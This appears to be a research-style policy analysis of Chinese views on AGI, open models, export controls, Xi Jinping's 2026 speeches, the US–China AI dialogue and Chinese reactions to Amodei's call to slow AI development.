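| Robin Li | Chief executive of Baidu | Building foundation models over and over is a tremendous waste (2023) |
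| Mei Hong | Computer scientist, Peking University | Enthusiasts generalise from isolated successes and promise too much (2024) |
| Tan Tieniu | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Provinces that all rush into AI will be left with overcapacity and bad debts (2025) |
| Zhu Songchun | Director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | The field is exciting on the surface and chaotic in substance (2025) |
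| Sun Weimin | Chief engineer of the internet regulator | Large models are overhyped and far from being production tools (2025) |
| Cai Fang | Labour economist, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | The gains from technology do not trickle down to employment (2025) |
| Wu Xiaoying | Economist, Peking University | Heavy investment in AI has not raised productivity across the economy (2025) |

Few of these people doubt that AGI is possible. Tan worries about provincial budgets and Cai Fang about workers. Zhu complains that large models have pushed basic research aside. He directs a state-backed programme to build AGI by a different method, so he would gain if the government agreed. Li called further large models wasteful when his company already had one. Liang told his investors much the same in 2026, predicting that China would end up with about four serious model makers. He presumably expects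 DeepSeek to be one of them.

The complaints about what models can do have become outdated fastest. Sun made his remark about production tools in April 2025. Qian reports that by February 2026 MiniMax said AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Fu also cites a survey in which most Chinese experts took a negative view of large language models, but it came out in March 2023, before China had a chatbot of its own.

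### Is China racing to AGI?

In a September 2025 essay in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Kristy Loke wrote that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They found that most influential policy advisers in China did not expect AGI soon, that the top leaders had not made it a national goal, and that there was no sign of a large state project to build it. In their view, American companies are racing one another and invoking Chinese AGI to escape regulation. Both want more cooperation with China, which gives them a reason to prefer this reading.

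Chan reached a similar conclusion five months later and proposed three tests. A government sprinting for AGI would import every good chip it could, gather the country's computing power in one place, and stop its companies from publishing their best models. Beijing was doing none of these. Chan thinks Chinese officials doubt that today's methods lead to AGI, expect to catch up if someone else builds it first, and see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity.

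When the Politburo used the Chinese term for AGI in 2023, People's Daily explained it in an article that Chan cites as evidence that the term meant "general" as opposed to "specialised" AI. But the same article equates general AI with "strong AI", which can generalise as people do. Its example is only a system that combines text, images and speech, so Chan's reading is still possible, but at least some people around the leadership had something close to AGI in mind. Chan also describes the founders inconsistently. In the newsletter, Chan says they talk about AGI openly and often, but in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan says AGI is "less discussed" among Chinese developers, with Liang and Wu as exceptions.

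Researchers at CSET make the most substantial case that China is pursuing AGI. Responding to two American op-eds, one of them by Eric Schmidt, that praised China for concentrating on applications while America chased AGI, they wrote that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They said it is following several routes at once: large models, AI modelled on the brain, brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites senior Chinese scientists who call it unwise to rely on language models alone. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes how state-funded institutes are trying out the embodied route across Wuhan.

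Much of this dispute is about the word "race". CSET shows that the Chinese state pays for research aimed at AGI. Chan and the Wire China article argue that the state does not put AGI ahead of its other goals. CSET's evidence doesn't contradict this, because a government can fund four routes to AGI and still give factories higher priority.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* contradicts them. The October 2025 article traces Beijing's AGI ambition to Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo, which it says "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". By that standard, any ambitious speech about AI would count as evidence, and it is hard to see what could count as evidence against the claim. The article also ties AGI to the targets of the AI Plus policy, which, as Chan notes, does not directly mention AGI. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks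 the question*, a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", the Believer similarly begins with the leadership's decade of heavy support for AI, which is not the same as support for AGI.

Private investment in AI in the United States was about 23 times China's in 2025, according to a Stanford report that Cai Cuihong cites. Cai warns that the figure leaves out Chinese government funds, but the main one, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, is too small to narrow the gap much. American Affairs puts it at 60 billion yuan. Liang thought that 50 billion would not be enough to train a single model of the largest size, and the fund has a whole industry to support. Fortune reported that the fund has invested in DeepSeek, so the state is knowingly backing a company that puts AGI before profit. The Bank of China has promised a trillion yuan, but for everything from chips to applications.

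**Computing power.** By peak ratings, the 50,000 GB300s that Liang wanted equal roughly 120,000 to 250,000 of Nvidia's older H200s, depending on whether he was counting single processors or the pairs in which Nvidia mounts them. Reuters's sources reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. If even half of those were there, a government determined to match the largest American model could have assembled the hardware to do it, but Beijing held the chips back.

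State support for AGI research is real but scattered. Beijing, Chongqing and Hefei each have an institute with general AI in its name, and local governments pay for halls where robots practise everyday tasks. No public budget shows how much of this money goes to AGI as Liang would understand it. Subsidies in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, hint at official priorities. According to American Affairs, the city pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product that manufacturers can use.

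Moonshot came close to the frontier with Kimi K3 despite a shortage of chips and without a state-run push. Cai Cuihong thinks the model shows that the American controls have failed to keep Chinese models away from the frontier. Beijing's lack of interest in AGI is less reassuring if founders who do want it are making progress anyway.

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced. She adds that foreigners may be listening for the wrong words. For example, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. People in Silicon Valley would call that a step towards self-improving AI, but the institute presented it as work on AI agents and tied it to the state's adoption targets.

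Qian expects Chinese AGI to come through robots and contact with the physical world, more slowly than in American plans. Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen give embodied AI a central role, as Qian says, but China's best-known developer does not. According to the leaked transcript, Liang expects AI to learn to improve itself before it gets a useful body, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI expect.

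It is harder to test whether Beijing would join a race once it was convinced. Qian quotes the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who fears that if China were convinced late, it would take greater risks to catch up. In a small example from 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. The OpenClaw agent also got officials' attention because of a specific danger.

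### Open models

Chan's test about published models has changed the most of the three since February 2026. Chinese companies still release many of their best models as open weights, but their freedom to do so is less secure.

Liang has given several reasons for openness. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile from January 2025, quotes an interview in which he called openness a cultural practice more than a business one and said it earns a company "soft power". By 2026 he was also telling investors that it gives employees a sense of achievement and holds the company together, according to 信報財經新聞's *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化*.

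He also explained why openness costs DeepSeek little. The company sets its prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months, which he equates with roughly a sixfold return. Other firms can host DeepSeek's models without paying for them, but their costs are higher, so they cannot make money at that price. They could easily undercut a company that wanted a hundredfold return. DeepSeek's openness is therefore weak evidence of generosity. A June commentary in Fortune (2026) gives a more general commercial reason: Chinese developers have less capital, fewer advanced chips and a smaller home market, so they use open models to win customers abroad.

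The government's tolerance of open models is also weaker evidence against a race than Chan suggests. A country that is behind has few secrets worth protecting, and it can use free models to take customers from the leader, as Di recommends. A better test will be whether Beijing still tolerates open models once a Chinese model has a capability that it would not want others to have.

Officials began to prepare for that in the summer. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says the authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss new export limits. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the heads of Chinese laboratories told visitors at a Shanghai conference that summer that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. Asia Society warns that the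 laboratories may be too confident.

On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exporting core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and paid connections. Open-source exports would get simplified licences, so a company might have to ask permission before publishing a new model that contains restricted technology. But the ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export.

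This moves partway in the direction that Chan said would be worth noticing. The ministry says it is worried about misuse, including AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself, and the exemptions protect the foreign sales of companies like Alibaba. Both are more consistent with a government that wants security and export revenue than with one trying to reach AGI first. But the draft undermines the contrast Xiao Qian drew in August between a country that guards AI and one that shares it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked transcript, questions whether DeepSeek fully controls its own future. Liang told investors that he would probably keep his most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, but under the draft the state could have a say in that too.

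### Who leads and who follows

Chinese media were free to report Liang's hopes for a singularity. The state-owned business outlet Yicai covered the transcript. *梁文锋和哈萨比斯两个为AGI下注的人* ("Liang Wenfeng and Hassabis, two men betting on AGI") (沈, 2026), published in a Hangzhou city newspaper, praised Liang and likened him to the founder of Google's DeepMind. Censors remove talk that the leadership considers dangerous, so the leadership evidently does not see talk of AGI that way. Chan adds that a government with a secret AGI programme would probably have told founders to stop using the term. But allowing this coverage does not mean the leadership shares Liang's views, and a local paper has its own reasons to celebrate a local billionaire.

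Liang expects machines to design their successors, while Di thinks superintelligence may never arrive. Both said so in Chinese, within a year of each other. This open disagreement is more informative than any one speaker's view, and it supports the judgement in American Affairs that Beijing has not chosen a single approach to AI. The scholars' preference for applications is less informative because it is official policy.

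Experts have probably shaped some policy wording. Qian points out that the Five-Year Plan's pairing of general models with industry models resembles an idea Zhou Bowen proposed in 2024 as a path to AGI. She also links the plan's reference to swarm intelligence to a 2025 speech by Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, but that link is doubtful because the State Council had already listed swarm intelligence as a research priority in 2017. Her most direct example of influence is Zheng Nanning's 2025 lecture to the Politburo, though the leaders choose their lecturers and may have picked one whose views they already liked.

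Some experts criticised wasteful investment before Xi did, and others did so after him. Tan Tieniu warned at the legislature's annual meetings in March 2025 that not every province needed its own AI projects. In July, Xi asked a party conference whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric cars. The economist Pan Helin, who advises the industry ministry, criticised local governments for blindly supporting new industries in late August, after Xi's remarks had made it safe to do so. Tan may have influenced Xi, or both may have been responding to the same half-empty data centres.

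Laboratories that want to build AGI have learned to pitch it in the government's terms. Qian describes state-backed institutes that present their research on agents and scientific discovery as part of AI Plus, and academics who write reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing and public data. An official could approve their proposals as plans for adopting AI without deciding whether China should pursue AGI.

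## What Xi Jinping told different audiences in 2026

Xi Jinping gave two major speeches on technology in July 2026. On 8 July he told Chinese scientists in Beijing to speed up the drive for self-reliance. On 17 July he told foreign leaders in Shanghai that AI needed openness, common rules and human control. The full Chinese text of both speeches is public, so readers can see how he adjusted his words to each audience.

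### Two speeches in nine days

The Beijing meeting combined the national science prizes with the assemblies of China's academies of science and engineering. About 4,300 people attended, according to Hubei Daily (2026), which printed the whole speech. Xi told them that scientific strength was increasingly the core of a country's competitiveness, and that the rise of AI "urges us on, and also forces us" (形势催人，也逼人). He said China therefore had to move faster towards self-reliance and become a leading power in science and technology by 2035. He asked for major state projects in AI and integrated circuits, and wanted China to secure its own supply of advanced research instruments, scientific data and journals. He also complained about wasted research money, corrupt equipment purchases and local officials who chase fashionable industries.

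Xi had delivered a similar message in February, when he visited a Beijing business park full of companies that make Chinese operating systems, databases and servers. He called technological self-reliance the key to building a strong modern country.

Xi gave the Shanghai speech at the opening ceremony of the World AI Conference, an annual event. He had never attended the ceremony before, according to Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS (2026). Heads of state, government and international organisations were among the guests, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xi encouraged open source and sharing, said that AI must always stay under human control, and called for a global governance system with an important role for the United Nations. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept"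 in AI. He named no country, but he was obviously referring to American chip controls.

Xi used 自立自强, the standard term for self-reliance, twice in his Beijing speech. His Shanghai speech didn't include that term, Mao's older phrase 自力更生, or the word 自主 ("independent"). He used 开放 ("openness") three times in Shanghai but never in Beijing.

| Theme | 8 July, to Chinese scientists | 17 July, to foreign leaders |
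|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Yes | No |
| Leading science power by 2035 | Yes | No |
| New whole-nation system | Yes | No |
| Chips | A priority for state projects | No |
| Development and security together | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Yes | Yes |
| International rules | More Chinese influence over them | A framework based on consensus |
| Openness and open source | No | Yes |
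| Human control of AI | No | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | No | Yes |
| Objection to stretching national security | No | Yes |
| AGI, military AI, jobs lost to AI | No | No |

The two speeches differed in subject as well as audience, which weakens the comparison. One was about science policy in general and the other about governing AI, so any leader would have said more about laboratories in the first and more about international cooperation in the second. The passages in which Xi discussed the same subject both times better show how his message changed with the audience.

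Xi's message differed most clearly on international rules. He told the scientists that China should publicise its proposals widely and gain more "discourse power" over how the world writes its rules. In Shanghai, where he was speaking to people whose agreement China needed, he talked about consensus and true multilateralism and did not say that he wanted more influence over the outcome.

In Beijing, Xi called for ethical standards, risk monitoring and better protection for key facilities, but he didn't mention human control. He did in Shanghai, where he also said that measures against losing control of AI should keep up with the technology. He had already raised this worry at home, with the Politburo in January.

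Xi said in Beijing that technology should "benefit the people" (造福人民) and in Shanghai that AI should "benefit humanity" (造福人类), a difference of one character in Chinese. He also said in Chinese that China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). In the official English translation, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The Chinese wording is the party's usual formula, but the English sounds like a promise to put safety first.

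### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi also announced in Shanghai that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had been founded there, a year after China proposed it. He presented it as an answer to the Global South (loosely, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) and as a way to unite countries behind the development and governance of AI. PTS counted 29 countries, about 15 per cent of the UN's members, that had signed up on the eve of the conference, while Asia Times (2026) reported AI partnerships with 28. The figures match if China is the twenty-ninth.

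He made three offers alongside it. Over the next five years, China would give people from developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses. It would build centres for AI applications with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It would also help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

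Generosity could be the best explanation for the weather system, because storm warnings save lives and are unlikely to earn China much money. But the offers look cheap, so they are weak evidence of generosity or any other motive. Xi gave no budget for any of them. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members, so an even split of the training places would give each country seven or eight a year.

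Finding customers is a plausible motive for the application centres, which could introduce foreign ministries and companies to Chinese products. Chinese developers need buyers abroad, and American restrictions may send some their way. On the afternoon of the Shanghai speech, Xi met Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, and proposed more cooperation on AI and faster work on a railway, according to Xinhua (2026). Four months later, Washington began to require licences for sales of advanced chips to five countries, including Thailand. Such a requirement gives a government more reason to consider a Chinese offer. Still, the training places and weather warnings will bring in little revenue for years, if ever.

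A desire for influence explains the whole package better, and the best evidence is the Beijing speech. Xi told a Chinese audience that he wanted China to have a greater say in international rules, and nine days later he opened an organisation that could give it one. Countries that train their officials in China and use Chinese systems may also find Chinese technical standards the easiest to adopt. Chinese scholars describe this more generously. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, writing in the state magazine Beijing Review, read Xi's speech as a call to make AI a shared resource and not a tool that a few countries monopolise.

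The leadership probably also wanted recognition. Xi came in person, called the organisation "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and described China as a responsible major country. Chinese state media and commentators were more boastful. According to Asia Times, they said Washington had sought talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China signed up its 28 partners. The dates contradict that account, since the American and Chinese presidents had agreed on the talks in May, two months before the conference.

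China's most likely motives are therefore influence and standing, with markets as a longer-term hope. The three are hard to separate because the same meeting can serve them all. One test would be whether China keeps paying for storm warnings in poor countries that decline to join WAICO or oppose China at the UN.

### Earlier government talks

The Chinese and American governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chinese officials protested against American technology restrictions, and American officials raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concludes that the meeting created a forum for later talks but produced no major agreement. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included that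 statement in their accounts of the meeting, which made it the clearest result of the period.

Official talks then lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the Tsinghua scholar Xiao (2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese side's announcement of the agreement a few days later. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to the United States.

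Chinese and US teams met in New York on 20 September, mainly to discuss trade. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic policy, led the Chinese team, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US team. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, at the end. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two sides' first dialogue on AI, despite their earlier AI talks in Geneva. The ministry may have been counting only talks under the new arrangement.

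### The Washington summit in two versions

Xi's state visit from 23 to 25 September came during an American quarrel over whether to slow AI development. The two governments published their results within a day of each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except in their terms for the technology.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
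|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | The two sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the U.S. formulation" |

The channel is meant to let either government warn the other about a serious AI incident, and some people compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side explained what would count as an incident or what a warning would have to contain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the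 new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

The U.S. and Chinese accounts differ on terminology, which shows why a reader should check both. Trump dislikes the word "AI" and had begun to call the technology "super intelligence". The White House then announced that China had agreed to do the same. Asked about this on 26 September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

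Beijing can respect another government's wording without adopting it. On the same day, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" or "AI" throughout. If Beijing had agreed to change its vocabulary, its announcement of the dialogue would have been the obvious place to start. The most likely explanation is that Chinese officials chose not to contradict Trump over something that did them no harm, and that the White House took their politeness as agreement.

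Beijing agreed to a dialogue about AI in general. Someone who later reads only the White House version might conclude from the American name that Beijing agreed to a dialogue about "superintelligence", the term researchers use for a machine that far surpasses people. The Chinese leadership has avoided that subject in its main public texts on AI.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Chinese officials spoke warmly about the dialogue in the following weeks but gave few details. On 28 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China wanted to keep talking to the United States but that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). His answer presents China to Washington as a willing partner,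 while assuring the countries Xi had courted in Shanghai that the two powers won't settle the rules without them.

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told the reporter to ask the Chinese department in charge, without naming it. Her reply suggests that the Foreign Ministry does not run the talks. It matters which department does, because those that handle trade, diplomacy and AI rules want different things from the talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that talks become "a channel rather than a process" when leaders endorse them but no agency can test models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up.

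After the summit, Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account linked to state television, quoted an unnamed person involved in the negotiations, who gave the most specific Chinese agenda. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue") lists three topics. The two sides would first try to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to. The third, broader topic is that China should take a full part in discussions of AI and more countries should have a voice. This agenda is far more concrete than anything the Foreign Ministry said, but it commits Beijing to very little because it comes from an anonymous source through an account often used to float official positions.

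Foreign minister Wang Yi repeated Xi's Shanghai language on 23 October, when he met the American businessman John Thornton and the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain under human control and wanted China and the United States to discuss rules that could apply worldwide. Like Xi, he paired "common security" with prosperity for all. Wang's audience was again foreign, so the repetition shows that the Shanghai wording had become China's standard message abroad but adds little evidence about priorities at home.

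On 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the next summit by saying that the dialogue should let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His phrase about keeping human judgment in command was close to Xi's about human control. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump, by contrast, had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

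A week after Bessent spoke, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

The leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, and Xi again changed his emphasis between audiences. On the first day, he presented AI to company executives as a source of growth. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026), he called China a huge testing ground where companies could try new technology in real conditions, and said history showed that "closing doors leaves one behind". The next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he urged the United States to work with China on AI's security risks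 and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the same gathering that he opposed global regulation of AI.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Guardrails between two countries would be compatible with Trump's opposition to global rules, but one report by a news aggregator is weak evidence for such an important agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship. It also reports that Xi called for concrete action on what the leaders had already settled, which he said was what mattered now.

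Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged, but Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they had not resolved their disputes over AI chips and export controls. On the day they met, the American rule against renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies took effect. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the truce. The rule also gave Xi, who had complained in July about countries that stretch the concept of national security, another argument for self-reliance.

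On 24 November, a caption in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month and mentioned no meeting. The caption accompanied an article by Abiri, who wanted the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. By then there was no public sign that the round had taken place. Officials could have met in the last days of the month, or could decide to count the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised round, much as the commerce ministry counted the trade talks in New York.

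### Deception, emphasis or two aims?

Xi gave the Beijing speech openly, which suggests he was not trying to deceive foreigners about self-reliance. Foreign members of the Chinese academies were in the hall, and he welcomed them at the start. A few hours later, Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) reported the call for self-reliance and the 2035 goal in English. China Daily's *Xi calls for advancing sci-tech innovation* (2026) added his claim that China was turning from a participant in world science into "a pioneer and leader". Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026) reported that by 14 July, three days before the Shanghai keynote, bookshops were selling the speech as a booklet.

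Xinhua's short English report also left out the part of the speech about ethics, security and global governance. English readers that day therefore saw Xi as more competitive than the scientists did, whereas a campaign to reassure foreigners would have had the opposite effect. In August, Global Times' *Decoding the Book of Xi Jinping* (2026) was still promoting self-reliance to foreigners, in an article that began with the World AI Conference.

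The two messages are also compatible. A country can make its own chips and still give away its AI models, and it can seek foreign partners while refusing to depend on any one of them. Chinese state media present the two aims together, as when Xinhua (2026), in a collection of foreign reactions to the Beijing speech, praised Xi for stressing both self-reliance and deeper involvement in governing technology worldwide. The aims also support each other, since partners in WAICO could become users of Chinese systems, and a country with its own chips has less to fear when it disagrees with Washington.

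The speeches therefore differ mostly in emphasis, but the choice of emphasis was self-serving. Xi spoke to foreign leaders in Shanghai about consensus just after telling Chinese scientists to win China more influence over the rules. His complaint about stretching national security is even weaker. His own concept of national security includes even culture and ecology, and China's internet regulator had used a security warning against Nvidia when the government probably wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. It was hypocritical to ask other countries to follow a standard that China does not apply to itself, though the complaint is a common one about American policy and Xi may well believe it.

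Later events cast more doubt on Xi's promise of openness than on his other promises. Three months after Xi encouraged open source in Shanghai in July, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on some AI technology. The draft would leave most AI free to export, so it does not prove that the July promise was false, but it suggests that China will support openness only as long as it is safe and useful for China. Xi did not mention that condition to the foreign leaders.

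Xi's statements about human control would be easier to test if the incident channel worked. He can talk about human control without committing China to anything, but a duty to report incidents would require China to tell Washington when a Chinese model had escaped its developers' control. So far, Chinese officials and state media have mostly used American examples to illustrate that danger.

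## Chinese replies to the 2026 call to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading AI developers must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him. Within two days the Chinese Foreign Ministry and several state newspapers had attacked the essay. The newspapers objected mostly to its call for tighter chip controls on China. The ministry never said whether China would slow down, although some foreign reports concluded that China had rejected a slowdown.

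### From the summer to the September essay

American company leaders had raised the idea earlier without provoking Beijing. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said publicly that safety might require deliberately slowing development. Chinese media gave this some coverage, but Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that it led to no official statements or major policy debate. The Foreign Ministry's tone on AI was mild at the time. On 5 June, its spokeswoman Mao Ning called the technology a new challenge for humanity to face together, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

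Some scholars examined the summer proposals. A commentary from Fudan University describes Anthropic's reasoning that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind its competitors and do little for safety. Anthropic therefore described a conditional pause, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together and outsiders could verify that they had. On the commentary's reading, both the United States and China would have to take part. It also discusses Anthropic's motives and how the company built its public image around safety.

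Beijing's dispute with Anthropic was meanwhile getting worse. In August The Next Web, a technology news site, called Anthropic the most hawkish of the American laboratories on China. Amodei wanted high-end chips kept out of the country, and he had accused Alibaba's Qwen team of distillation, or training one model on the output of another. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television, accused Anthropic of bad behaviour. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account also said that Washington must prove its companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before substantive talks could begin. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry rejected American accusations of large-scale distillation ten days later.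 Beijing would probably have been suspicious of anything Amodei published that month.

Amodei wrote in his essay that America's ability to slow down would depend on its lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he therefore asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation.

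The controls were part of how the slowdown would work. If American developers were six months ahead, for example, they could delay by up to six months and still be first. A one-year delay would require a longer lead, and one way to get it would be to hold Chinese developers back. Much of the burden of the American slowdown would then fall on China, so Chinese readers could not easily judge the slowdown separately from the controls.

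### The spokesman's answer

According to Xinhua's Chinese report, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun on 14 September about the executives' call for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Guo replied that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. He then said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest, as translated in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

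In English, "fear-mongering" sounds like a dismissal of warnings about dangerous AI. The Chinese phrase, 散播各种威胁叙事, means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", and it could equally refer to stories about a threat from China. State television presented it in the second sense. Its summary, which Yicai carried, says the question was about American companies that call China's AI a threat to the United States, and doesn't mention the slowdown. Xinhua's Chinese headline instead uses "AI threat narratives", which suggests the first sense. The ministry may have wanted a phrase that covered both.

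Judging by other official texts, Guo was probably not dismissing fear of AI as such. The national standards committee's Framework 3.0, released the same month, also warned about loss of control. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Qiushi, the party's theory journal, warned two months later of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The party is unlikely to have published this in its own journal if it considered such warnings fear-mongering.

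### What the critics objected to

Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the capital's party committee, had attacked the essay a day before Guo spoke. Its Chinese-language article accused America's "tech right" of serving up a "Cold War script". The article said that Amodei's appeal looked like a call for "anti-involution" (反内卷), the Chinese government's own term for curbing ruinous competition between companies, but that this was a disguise.

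Global Times took the same line in an editorial, saying that the essay's true target was China's AI development, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported. An expert quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". Further editorials in Global Times and China Daily described a two-step plan in which America would hold Chinese companies back and then use its lead to build a global safety regime. The editors saw this as an attempt to shut China out of international AI governance. Amodei had openly asked for the first step, but the editors inferred the exclusion of China. Sheehan and Zhuang find that these articles touched only lightly on the slowdown itself.

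The same newspapers accepted that AI carries risks. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in the Global Times on the day Guo spoke, Chen (2026) argues that declaring a winner of the AI race would not remove shared risks, and urges the major powers to cooperate.

Other critics questioned the Americans' motives. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), in Global Times, quotes the trade researcher Li Yong, who called talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that these companies were still adding computing power, preparing new models and planning to sell shares. That is a fair reason for doubt, but a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow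 down might also keep racing because it fears that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

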